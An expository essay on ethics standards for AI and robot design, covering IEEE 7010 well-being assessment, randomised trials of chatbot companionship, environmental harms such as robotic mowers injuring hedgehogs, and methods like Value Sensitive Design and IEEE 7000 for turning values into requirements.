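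Revenue is a reasonable measure of well-being for a product like a sandwich, since people presumably buy what makes their lives better. It is a much weaker measure for a care robot, because the nursing home pays and the residents live with it, and weaker still for a chatbot that flatters its users. In *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)*, Laura Musikanski (2020), who co-chaired the committee on well-being, calls a manufacturer's wish to avoid harm "immaterial" when it optimises the product for sales and profit. That goes too far, because such a wish can still change a design, but she is right that a statement of good intentions is not evidence of a good result.

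IEEE draws its idea of well-being from two sources that don't fit together perfectly. One is the guidelines on subjective well-being that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, wrote for national statistical offices. Their core question is how satisfied people are with life as a whole these days, from 0 to 10. The other source is the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge a life by what the person is actually able to do and be, such as moving around freely, staying healthy or taking part in a community.

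Life-satisfaction scores and the capability approach can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose a nursing home resident has not been outside for three years, no longer expects to go out, and rates her life at 8 on the OECD question. That is a good score, and a robot that could take her to the park might not raise it at all. On the capability approach, the robot gives her something important even on days when she chooses to stay in. Sen's best-known objection to satisfaction measures is that people in poor conditions learn to want less. Capability measures raise a different concern, that experts may credit a person with a benefit she doesn't care about. IEEE sensibly recommends using both kinds of measure together, but it doesn't say which should prevail when they conflict. The phrase "a primary criterion" also leaves the priority of well-being unclear, because a company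 may have several primary criteria.

### IEEE 7010 step by step

The IEEE 7010 standard sets out a procedure, called a well-being impact assessment, for finding out how a system affects well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe the assessment's five activities. All four named authors belonged to the group that wrote the standard, so they know it well but are probably less critical of it than some outsiders would be. The standard defines well-being broadly, as the lasting physical, mental and social flourishing of individuals, communities and whole populations, with their economic needs met and a thriving natural environment around them.

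The care-robot team would begin by writing an internal analysis of what the robot is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it was not meant for), who else it may affect, and how likely the good and bad effects are. The team would then discuss these guesses with the people concerned in interviews and focus groups. Schiff and colleagues want this consultation to go well beyond ordinary product testing. A company that sells software to schools should expect to talk to pupils, parents, teachers and administrators, and a company that sells to criminal courts should talk to people going through them. The care-robot team would talk to residents, nurses, cleaners and visiting relatives, as well as the manager who orders the robot.

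Next the team chooses its indicators, which are the things it will measure. IEEE 7010 groups them into twelve domains:

- affect (feelings), satisfaction with life, and psychological well-being
- health, education, work and economy
- community, culture, government and human settlements
- environment

The standard supplies sample indicators for each domain, taken from surveys that researchers have validated. The team puts the indicators it selects on a "dashboard" and records each one's source and domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes made to it. Changes are often necessary because many of the indicators describe whole countries, while a care robot affects one building. For this robot, the team might pick residents' life satisfaction, how often residents feel lonely, the number of falls and nurses' job satisfaction.

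The team then plans whom to collect data from, how, and how often. It takes a baseline before the robot arrives, to compare with later results. It also collects data from people who resemble the users but don't have the robot. Without this comparison, the team might credit the robot with an improvement that came from a new cook or a mild winter. Schiff and colleagues admit that even then, it is hard to trace a change to one product, but they argue that this is a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it.

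After some months the team analyses the results and uses them to improve the robot. IEEE 7010 gives the least direction for this activity. According to Schiff and colleagues, it does not specify every action a company should take, because that depends on the product, its effects and the company's circumstances. The last activity is to repeat the cycle, revising the indicators as the team learns what matters. Schiff and colleagues present reporting the results to users and others as optional.

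Measuring well-being carries risks for the people measured. Heart-rate data, recordings of facial expressions and answers about loneliness are all sensitive, and a care home resident may feel unable to refuse a survey from the home. IEEE 7010 refers to data protection law on this but sets no rules of its own.

When Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2020, there were no case studies of the standard's use. IEEE has since begun a follow-on document about applying it to corporate reporting and the United Nations' development goals. The document will refer to recognised indicators but set no metrics. IEEE also runs the *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* to turn the earlier work into practical methods and tools. In May 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published an alternative procedure for companies, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence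 (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems in general.

### When the average rises and one group loses

Suppose a manufacturer supplies robots to a nursing home with 100 residents, 25 of whom have severe hearing loss. It measures residents' life satisfaction from 0 to 10 before the robots arrive and again six months later. It takes the same measurements at the same times in a similar home without robots, where scores rise by 0.1 both for residents with severe hearing loss and for the others.

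| Residents | Before | After | Change | Change minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 who hear well | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| 25 with severe hearing loss | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| All 100 | 5.75 | 6.20 | +0.45 | +0.35 |

On average the robots have done some good. But the residents with hearing loss cannot follow the robots' speech, and the nurses now visit everyone less often because the robots do the rounds. The residents with hearing loss started out less satisfied than the others, and the gap has grown from 1.0 to 2.4 points.

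A team that follows IEEE 7010 well has a fair chance of noticing that residents with hearing loss are worse off, since it should have interviewed them at the start. The manufacturer could hardly argue that only the average matters, because the standard's purpose, as AI Standards Hub reproduces it, is to increase and safeguard well-being "at the individual, population, and societal levels". But the team would see the harm only if it split the results by hearing, and the five activities, as Schiff and colleagues describe them, do not require that split.

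If it does, the standard has no rule for weighing 25 losers against 75 winners, and it sets no size of loss that would stop a launch. If a point of satisfaction counts equally for everybody, the robots are worth having. As with the warehouse robot, the answer changes if the losers' points are given enough extra weight, which here means more than three times as much. The ACM code's priority for the less advantaged would favor giving the losers more weight, though the code gives no figure either. In practice the manufacturer should first try to avoid the trade-off, for example by adding captions to the robot's screen and guaranteeing a fixed number of visits from nurses, and then measure again.

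Effects on small groups are also harder to measure precisely. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points and the other home has the same mix of residents. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.6 points for residents who hear well and about 1.1 for those who don't, so the gain of 0.7 is statistically significant but the equally large loss is not. A careless analyst could report a proven benefit and "no significant harm". Assessors who want to protect minorities need to survey more of them, or accept weaker evidence for harm than they require for benefit.

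### What trials of chatbots have found

Chatbots are the easiest A/IS to test in this way, since researchers can assign thousands of people to different versions at little cost. The best-known trial, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

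People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier (a regression coefficient of 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and depended on it more emotionally (0.10), after adjusting for each person's starting level. The trial can't show that time with ChatGPT made them lonelier, because participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier for some other reason may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain it.

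*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a stronger design later that year. It randomised how companionable the chatbot was. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to one that joked, confided and claimed to care. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

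The warmer versions were 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, and people felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations with them ended. They also wanted more AI companionship in future. Yet after a month, the added warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was also close to zero (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects, in either direction, of making a chatbot warmer. They do not show whether using any chatbot at all is good for people. Kirk and colleagues compared the month of daily use with a single conversation, but they did not randomly assign people to the two.

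*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to answering that question because it compared chatbot users with a control group that played word games. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health over three weeks. Surveys of people who already use companions report worse outcomes. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The surveys can't show whether heavy use over a long period does harm that ten minutes a day for a few weeks does not, or whether people whose social lives are shrinking turn to companions.

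An average near zero may also conceal gains and losses that cancel out, as the nursing-home example suggests. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. It describes similar systems intensifying whatever emotional state the user was already in, with good results for some and bad for others. The interviews cannot show how common either result is. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, looked for hidden harm more directly. They gave 2,302 British adults a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships, or, for the control group, about hobbies. About three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice. After two to three weeks, their well-being did not differ from the control group's (−0.02, with an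 interval from −0.07 to 0.04). The researchers also counted the individuals who had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, and found about 6 to 8%, with similar rates among those who had discussed problems and those who had discussed hobbies. These results are reassuring about a single conversation with a filter for harmful advice, as this one had, but they are weak evidence about the effects of nightly conversations over a year.

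A product designed for well-being may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot coaches students in techniques from well-being research. Students who used it reported small gains, including less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. The trials used different people and different measures, so ranking the products would be rash. Still, the result is what one would expect from Principle 2, since a team that aims for well-being from the start is more likely to achieve it than a team that only tries to make a chatbot pleasant.

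### Objections to measuring benefit this way

Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, and the disagreement affects design. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Suppose that one evening the care robot could play a resident the old comedies that make her laugh most, leave her alone to finish a letter, as she has asked, or coax her to dinner with friends she has been neglecting. A hedonist would probably choose the comedies, a desire theorist the letter and an objective-list theorist the dinner.

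Over a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Whether continued access was good for them depends on the theory of well-being. It was good for them if well-being consists in satisfying desires, though perhaps not if only the desires they would have on reflection count. On the view that well-being consists in pleasure, access was doing them less and less good.

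IEEE 7010 includes indicators related to each theory of well-being. Affect is close to pleasure, satisfaction with life is a rough guide to whether people are getting what they want, and health, education and community would appear on most objective lists. When the indicators agree, a design team can act without deciding which theory is right. For example, a robot that leaves residents in pain, frustrated and friendless is bad on every theory. When the indicators disagree, the dashboard shows the conflict but doesn't resolve it. The standard is therefore more useful for identifying bad designs than for choosing between two decent ones, a choice usually best made by asking the resident.

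Cultural differences also make well-being harder to measure. A robot that lets a resident dress without human help improves her life if she takes pride in dressing herself, but it takes away something she values if her family sees being dressed by a daughter as a sign of love. People in different countries also use a 0-to-10 scale differently, so a 7 may not mean the same thing everywhere. Comparing people with their own baseline removes much of the scale problem. Consulting them about the indicators helps with differences in values, but two homes may then measure different things, making it impossible to tell which did better. Consultation can also go wrong if the loudest members of a community speak for the rest. Existing trials offer little help, since most of those described here used British or American participants.

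The practical objection is that effects on well-being are slow, small and hard to attribute. Ibrahim and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects they found after three weeks would grow or level off over months or years. Detecting small effects also takes very large samples. A simple two-group trial needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, although adjusting for baseline scores can reduce that number considerably. A company with a hundred million users can easily run such a trial, but the manufacturer of a robot used in twelve nursing homes will have to rely on larger effects, on intermediate signs such as falls and hours of human contact, and on what residents tell it. This evidence is weaker than a large trial would provide, but much better than sales figures.

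Gaming is the most serious of these problems, because it gets worse the more weight companies give the measure. Once people are rewarded for hitting a measure, it stops being a good measure, which economists call Goodhart's law. A manufacturer whose bonus depends on life satisfaction could have the robot ask about it just after playing a resident's favourite song. A measure can also mislead developers who act in good faith. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who tuned its chatbot on ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much people would like a warm one a month later, and would learn nothing about their health.

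Using several indicators makes the results harder to game, and so does taking the indicators from established surveys. But under IEEE 7010 the company chooses the indicators, collects and analyses the data, and decides whether to publish. The obvious remedy is to borrow from clinical trials. The company would fix its indicators and the groups it will compare before launch, have an outsider survey users some weeks after they start using the product, and publish the results whatever they are. The standard already recommends recording where each indicator came from and why the team chose it, and the outsider could start from that record.

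## The duty to the environment and to other living things

IEEE 7010 includes the environment among its twelve domains of well-being, on the view that people flourish in healthy surroundings. A hedgehog under a hedge, or a forest that nobody visits, fits less easily into a measure of human well-being. Most design codes include some duty to the environment, but their drafters seldom explain whether designers should protect nature for people's sake or for its own.

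### What each code requires

Under Principle 1.1 of the ACM code, computing professionals should promote environmental sustainability "both locally and globally", because human well-being requires a safe natural environment. Principle 1.2 lists unjustified damage to the environment as a harm, along with damage to property and reputation. The IEEE code includes a clause on sustainable development and a duty to disclose promptly any factor that might endanger the public or the environment. The duty to disclose is the most definite of these, because it is clear whether an engineer who learns that a robot's discarded batteries are poisoning a stream has told anyone.

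IEEE lists sustainability, along with privacy and fairness, as an example of an ethical value in its statement of IEEE 7000's purpose. Managers and stakeholders also consider the environment when they rank the values a project has identified. One of the seven ranking criteria, quoted in full in Spiekermann and Winkler's *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022), is "The environment is maximally preserved." This makes more sense as a comparison, in which the team prefers whichever of two possible rankings is likely to do less damage. Read literally, it would rule out every product, since not building the care robot would preserve more of the environment than any way of building it. The criterion has no unit, threshold or stated weight against the other six.

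BSI's descriptions of its hazard guide differ on whether ethical hazards include environmental ones. On the project page for the revision, BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, ethical hazards include "psychological, social and environmental hazards". The same sentence in the description of the published edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), mentions only psychological and social hazards. The 2016 edition covered the environment as one of four groups in its table of hazards. BSI reworked that table for the 2023 edition but announced no plan to remove a group, so the shorter wording probably reflects a change to the description, not to the guide's scope.

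IEEE asks for more in *Ethically Aligned Design*. It says creators should define human well-being to include ecological health, a safe climate and access to nature. They should prioritise avoiding harm, intended or not, to the Earth's natural systems, and design systems that support existing certification schemes, such as Energy Star for appliances and LEED for buildings. These are mostly duties of non-maleficence. IEEE also mentions restoring damaged nature, which would be beneficence, but mainly as a subject for a future committee to study.

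UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, makes the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems one of four core values, on a level with human rights. It also includes a rule against using AI systems whose negative effects on the environment are disproportionate. None of the engineering codes contains such a rule. But UNESCO addressed the Recommendation mainly to governments, and "disproportionate" is open to interpretation.

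### Do human and environmental benefit ever conflict?

*Ethically Aligned Design* states that benefits to humanity and to the natural environment "should not be at odds" because "the former depends on the latter". People cannot live without breathable air, fertile soil and a tolerable climate, but it doesn't follow that every benefit to people is also good for the environment. For example, humanity depends on forests as a whole, but a family may still be better off for clearing one acre.

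Driverless cars show how the duty to benefit people and the duty to the environment can conflict. IEEE suggests that these cars could cut greenhouse gas emissions and free land for green space. Suppose a driverless car uses 20% less energy per kilometre than an ordinary one. Its owner can now sleep or work on the way, so she takes a job further from home and travels 40% further. She then uses 12% more energy for travel than before (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12). This harms the environment, even though she is better off by her own account and probably on any measure in IEEE 7010.

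A technology may also benefit some people while harming others. IEEE points out that the environmental damage from technology falls mostly on poorer people, and that companies often leave this damage out of their decisions. If the damage falls on strangers or on people not yet born, a customer can benefit from a product all her life without being harmed by it.

Elizabeth Gibbons, who chaired the committee on sustainable development for *Ethically Aligned Design*, explained in IEEE Spectrum that the committee had adopted the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals as a proxy for what benefits humanity, to avoid a long debate on the question. The goals cover the climate, oceans and wildlife as well as poverty, health and economic growth. Designers therefore have a widely accepted list, but a system can advance one goal and set back another, as when a drone service brings medicines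 to remote villages and scares nesting birds from a wetland.

"Should not be at odds" is better read as advice to look for designs that avoid the conflict, such as routing the drone around the wetland in the nesting season. As a statement of fact, it is false, and a team that believed it might not look for conflicts at all.

### For people's sake or its own

Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and intrinsic value if it matters for its own sake. *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to define two kinds of anthropocentrism, or human-centred ethics. Strong anthropocentrists hold that only humans have intrinsic value, while moderate anthropocentrists hold that other living things have some, but less than humans.

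There are several alternatives to anthropocentrism. Sentiocentrists give equal consideration to every animal that can suffer, but not to plants. Biocentrists extend moral concern to all living things, and ecocentrists to whole ecosystems. These views can conflict. An ecocentrist might welcome a robot that kills an invasive predator to save an island's seabirds, while a sentiocentrist would have to count the predator's suffering too.

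*Ethically Aligned Design* contains more than one of these views. IEEE states that biodiversity and ecological integrity have "intrinsic merit beyond simply their instrumental value to humans", a claim no strong anthropocentrist could accept. Yet the heading above that sentence presents harmless technology as a way "to safeguard human well-being", and the recommendations below it include ecological health in the definition of human well-being. A team that followed only the recommendations would have no reason to protect a species that made no difference to people.

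Economists also distinguish between weak and strong sustainability. Weak sustainability requires only that the combined value of natural assets and everything people have made does not fall, so a society may use up nature if it builds something worth at least as much. Strong sustainability requires that the value of natural assets does not fall, or at least the value of those that nothing else can replace.

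Suppose a company drains a wetland worth £10 million to build a data centre worth £15 million. Total value rises by £5 million, so the project passes the test of weak sustainability, but it fails the strong test because the wetland is lost. A person may favour strong sustainability purely for the sake of people. If the wetland protected a town from flooding and nothing else could, losing it would be a disaster for the townspeople even if wetlands had no intrinsic value.

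### Robotic lawnmowers and hedgehogs

A robotic lawnmower can benefit its owner and hurt no person but still maim an animal. Some owners run their mowers after dark, when hedgehogs are active. Hedgehogs are declining in several western European countries, and more of them now live near people.

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) drove 18 models of robotic lawn mower at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They tested each model 12 times, on carcasses of four sizes in three positions, for 216 tests in total. In 36 of these, the mower passed over a small juvenile and left no visible injury. The blades injured the carcass in 45 of the other 180 tests, causing damage that ranged from small punctures to disembowelment and one partial decapitation. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, even those with cameras or ultrasonic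 sensors, and none detected the smallest juveniles.

| Feature | Tests | Injuries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blades | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Pivoting blades | 130 | 18 | 14% |
| Skid plate | 38 | 1 | 3% |
| No skid plate | 142 | 44 | 31% |

Seven of the models injured no hedgehog carcasses, while one Honda model injured eight of nine. Manufacturers could therefore already build mowers that usually spare hedgehogs, but buyers could not easily tell which models these were.

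The standards body CENELEC wrote its safety standard for robotic mowers to protect people. One measure in the standard stops the blades when something lifts or tilts the machine. In some tests, a hedgehog carcass raised the front of the mower and the blades stopped within seconds. In others, the mower rode over the carcass with its blades still turning. The machines were on sale in Europe and presumably met the standard, so a mower that meets it can still cut a hedgehog open.

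A second study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023), tested 19 models and combined the results with the earlier data. Some mowers again caused injuries and others did not, but the researchers found no clear effect of any technical feature. The findings probably differ partly because the 2021 analysis treated a dozen tests of the same machine as independent, which exaggerates the evidence about features that only a few machines share. The second analysis allowed for differences between models. If nobody is sure which feature protects hedgehogs, a standard that requires skid plates could fail to protect them, so it is safer to test what the whole machine does.

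Rasmussen and colleagues propose a test of whether a mower is safe for hedgehogs. The mower drives at hedgehog dummies of two sizes in three positions, 20 times for each combination, or 120 runs in total. It fails if the blades cause an injury in any run. To be labelled safe for hedgehogs, it must also never drive over a dummy, even harmlessly. It may push a dummy gently if the contact makes it turn away.

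The test is strict but can't prove that a mower is harmless. A machine that injures one hedgehog in 20 would almost certainly fail, since its chance of completing 120 runs without an injury is 0.95^120, or about 0.2%. A machine that injures one in 100 would have about a 30% chance of causing no injuries. The dummy also has to behave like a real animal. Rasmussen and colleagues chose the positions using a companion study, *Facing Danger*, in which live hedgehogs faced a disarmed mower and tended either to run away or to stand their ground. The collision tests also don't show how often hedgehogs and mowers meet, although Anne Berger, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford that mower injuries place "an enormous burden" on many hedgehog care centres.

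The researchers want the test added to the European mower standard. By June 2025 they had a 3D-printed dummy, and Hedgehog Street's *Research* (2025) reported that the manufacturers' federation, the European Garden Machinery Federation, would soon introduce a hedgehog test. Most of the 2023 experiments took place in the test hall of Husqvarna, a leading mower manufacturer. A test run by the industry would be welcome, but buyers would have more reason to trust a label from an independent laboratory.

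The design codes would give a mower designer uneven help. The duty in *Ethically Aligned Design* concerns natural systems, and the ACM code's concerns the environment, so both apply more clearly to the decline of a species than to the death of one animal. If hedgehogs were as common as rats, killing one would make no measurable difference to any natural system, but it would hurt the animal just as much. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI came closer to covering individual animals in 2019. It wrote, in a passage that PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being* reproduces, that developers should treat "other sentient beings" as stakeholders throughout a system's life. IEEE 7000 relies on stakeholders who can explain what they value, so under that standard a person would have to represent the hedgehog's interests.

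Running the mower by day and checking the lawn first would prevent most of the harm to hedgehogs with almost no inconvenience to the owner. A designer could make daytime operation the default setting without deciding whether a hedgehog matters as much as a person, as long as she accepts that it matters a little.

### The charge that AI ethics is too human-centred

Rigley and colleagues examined whether documents that call themselves human-centred neglect the rest of nature. They collected 146 AI ethics standards published between 2011 and 2021, using "standards" loosely to include company principles and government reports. For each, they recorded whether it mentioned humans, whether it mentioned animals or the environment, whether its core principles did, and whether it used a term such as "human-centred".

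All 146 standards expressed concern for humans, and 26% expressed some concern for nonhumans. Among the standards with core principles, 69% had a principle about benefiting or respecting humans and 20% had one that covered nonhumans. The 27% of standards that called themselves human-centred left nonhumans out more often than the rest. Professional associations, which include engineering societies, mentioned nonhumans most often, and private companies mentioned them least.

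The counts support the claim of neglect, but the evidence linking it to human-centredness is weaker. The researchers list only 22 human-centred standards with relevant principles, and two of those are versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. They compared percentages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. Some of their coding is also doubtful. They cite a Future of Life Institute principle, that people should manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", as an example of conserving natural resources, but it reads more naturally as a call for enough money and effort.

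Rigley and colleagues conclude that IEEE, in *Ethically Aligned Design*, values nature only for the benefit of humans, and they quote its definition of well-being, which covers environmental factors "that enhance human life". Their conclusion fits the principles and most of the recommendations, but they overlook the sentence about intrinsic merit five pages after the definition. They also class the EU expert group's guidelines as human-centred, even though the guidelines name other sentient beings as stakeholders.

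In 2021, Andrea Owe and Seth Baum reached a similar conclusion about the neglect of nonhumans in AI ethics. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of the 84 sets of principles that Jobin and colleagues had surveyed, or in 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence. In two academic collections on AI ethics, the few chapters devoted to nonhumans were about the moral status of AI, not of animals.

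Owe and Baum begin their argument for change with the biological fact that humans are animals and part of nature. Much of what people value in human lives, such as welfare, also exists in other species, so valuing it in a human but not in a pig looks like bias. An opponent would have to name a quality that all humans and no other animals have, and explain why it should decide whether suffering matters. Newborn babies lack rationality, the quality usually proposed.

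The philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse apply the same reasoning to particular systems, including driverless cars that may hit animals and automated systems that manage factory farms. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) cites them in support of a wider AI ethics. Its literature search found only five papers in the field that argued for extending moral concern and considered animals.

Defenders of human-centred ethics reply that duties to people already cover most environmental harm. Kant thought people should not wantonly destroy nature because others may have a use for it and because cruelty damages a cruel person's character. The philosopher Bryan Norton went further, arguing in his convergence hypothesis that people who take a long enough view of human interests, including those of future generations, will support much the same policies as people who value nature for itself. *Anthropocentrism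 as the scapegoat of the environmental crisis* (Droz, 2022), a review of writing in five languages, examines the common claim that human-centred thinking caused the crisis. The title suggests that Droz thinks human-centred thinking gets more blame than it deserves.

The reply succeeds for pollution and climate change. Rigley and colleagues warn that a human-centred ethic may permit "devastating energy consumption and emissions", but emissions on that scale would devastate people too, so a designer who cares only about humans has ample reason to cut them. The researchers concede that even strong anthropocentrists should be concerned. A company that ignores its emissions is usually neglecting distant or future people, and the remedy is to give those people's interests proper weight.

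The reply is much weaker for animals as individuals. Suppose a control system lets a poultry farm keep 20% more chickens in the same shed, adjusting the air and feed so precisely that none of the extra birds die early, and the meat is cheaper and safe to eat. If the birds are more crowded and miserable, human interests alone give the designers little reason to object, apart from the distress of people who find out, but a sentiocentrist would object. The choice of moral theory therefore affects the design, and most of the codes offer no guidance on it. Adding "and other sentient beings" to a list of stakeholders, as the EU group did, would at least require the team to discuss the birds.

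### What designers can now measure

Energy and carbon are the easiest parts of the environmental duty to express in numbers. A 2024 international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, gives a formula for the carbon intensity of software:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is the electricity the software uses, I is the carbon emitted per unit of electricity, M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is a unit of use, such as one prompt to a chatbot.

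In August 2025, Google estimated that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. After allowing for its clean energy purchases, it put the carbon emissions from its electricity at roughly 95 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity for one such prompt accounts for about 0.023 grams of carbon dioxide. Google adds 0.010 grams for hardware and other sources, which makes about 0.03 grams in all.

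These figures depend heavily on what Google decided to count. When it counted only the chips working on a prompt, and left out idle machines, supporting processors and cooling, the estimate fell from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours. Counting clean energy purchases makes an even larger difference. ISO/IEC 21031 does not allow them to lower the score, so on a grid that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same prompt would come to about 0.09 grams, three times Google's figure. The estimate also excludes the energy used to train the model.

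Standards bodies are trying to decide which environmental effects companies should measure. *ISO/IEC TR 20226*, published in 2025, surveys the environmental effects of AI systems over their life cycle, including energy, carbon, pollution and waste, and describes possible metrics. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. In 2025, IEEE was still developing P7100, a full standard for measuring the environmental impacts of AI. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption.

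IEEE's Planet Positive 2030 programme released *Strong Sustainability by Design* as a draft in 2023. It is a collection of guidance, not a standard that a company can conform to. As the title indicates, its contributors want technology to maintain and restore ecosystems instead of trading them for other kinds of wealth. That aim needs a different measure from the carbon emissions of a prompt. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, but if people had sent 40 times as many prompts, total energy use would still have risen by about a fifth.

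To keep total damage down, a design team would have to set a yearly budget for the whole product and decide in advance what to cut if demand exceeds it. A billion prompts a day, at 0.24 watt-hours each, would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. Animals and habitats would need separate budgets, because a solar-powered mower can have an excellent carbon score and still injure hedgehogs.

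## How a value becomes a system requirement

Before an engineer can design a chatbot to "protect the environment", somebody has to choose a specific requirement, such as using no more than 88 gigawatt-hours a year. The value itself doesn't supply that figure. In *Design for values* (2024), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes a tool for turning values into design requirements, called a values hierarchy, which he first proposed in 2013. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

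### Each step down adds a judgement

Van de Poel used housing for laying hens as an example in a lecture that the Delft Design for Values Institute reported in *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). The value is animal welfare, and the norms that serve it include giving hens enough living space and nests to lay in. The norm about space becomes a requirement for at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, slightly less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

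To get from animal welfare to a requirement of 450 square centimetres per hen, somebody first has to know about hens and decide that space matters to them. Somebody then has to decide how much crowding is acceptable, and probably also what farmers can afford. A critic could therefore accept the value of animal welfare and the norm of enough space, and still find the number indefensible. The reasoning is easier to follow from the number back to the value. The 450 square centimetres are there to provide living space, and living space is for the hen's welfare, though 2,000 square centimetres would have the same justification.

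The institute's blogger would add a level between value and norm that states what the designers take the value to mean. If welfare means meeting the needs a hen has in nature, the designers will soon think of nests. If it means how the hen feels, they may want to measure her stress. Somebody at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about hens would build a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed this was an important moral question but said his approach did not cover it.

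The requirements for a health app designed for privacy depend on what privacy means. If it means secrecy, Van de Poel explains, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what and a database to record their decisions. If it means that information goes only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers have to settle those norms beforehand and build them in. Three teams could each design for privacy and produce apps that fail to meet one another's requirements. Politicians and engineers often overlook how much the meaning of a value matters, according to Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*.

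### Value Sensitive Design

The best-known method for building values into technology is Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed in the field of human-computer interaction. A design team works out what the values at stake mean, asks the people concerned what they care about, and examines how features of the technology help or hinder those values. The team considers both direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. For the care robot, a resident is a direct stakeholder and her visiting daughter may be an indirect one.

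Friedman and her co-author David Hendry list 17 techniques for this work. In one, "value dams and flows", the team usually includes a feature that most stakeholders want and avoids one that some strongly oppose.

Some critics of Value Sensitive Design complain that it has no moral theory behind it, so it can't distinguish a moral value from a mere preference. Others complain that it takes too many values to be universal. Van de Poel suggests that both complaints arise because designers work among people who disagree about values, and he thinks it would be a mistake to commit the method to one moral theory. Spiekermann and Winkler credit the method with more than 200 case studies but object that it gives companies no fixed sequence of steps to follow. IEEE 7000 is largely an attempt to supply one. Sarah Spiekermann, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, wrote the first draft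 of the standard.

### The five processes of IEEE 7000

The ISO/IEC/IEEE text divides the work into five processes. Four lead from an idea to a design, and the fifth, on transparency, accompanies them.

A team begins by exploring the context. It writes a "concept of operations", which outlines what the system will do, for whom and where, and checks whether the idea is feasible. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) use the example of a household robot whose only ethical rule is to tell the truth to show why the setting matters. If the household is hiding a dissident from an oppressive government, the robot will tell the police where he is.

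They also advise the team to include its main suppliers in the analysis and to find out whether it can get access to their systems. If the care robot sends residents' speech to a cloud company for transcription, the residents' privacy depends on that company too.

The team then elicits values, which means finding out what people affected by the system care about. Team members and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each drawn from a moral theory:

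- Utilitarianism: if people used the robot on a large scale, what good and bad consequences would it have, and for whom?
- Virtue ethics: what would the robot do to people's characters in the long run?
- Duty ethics: which of the team members' own principles, important enough that they want society to keep them, would the robot support or threaten?

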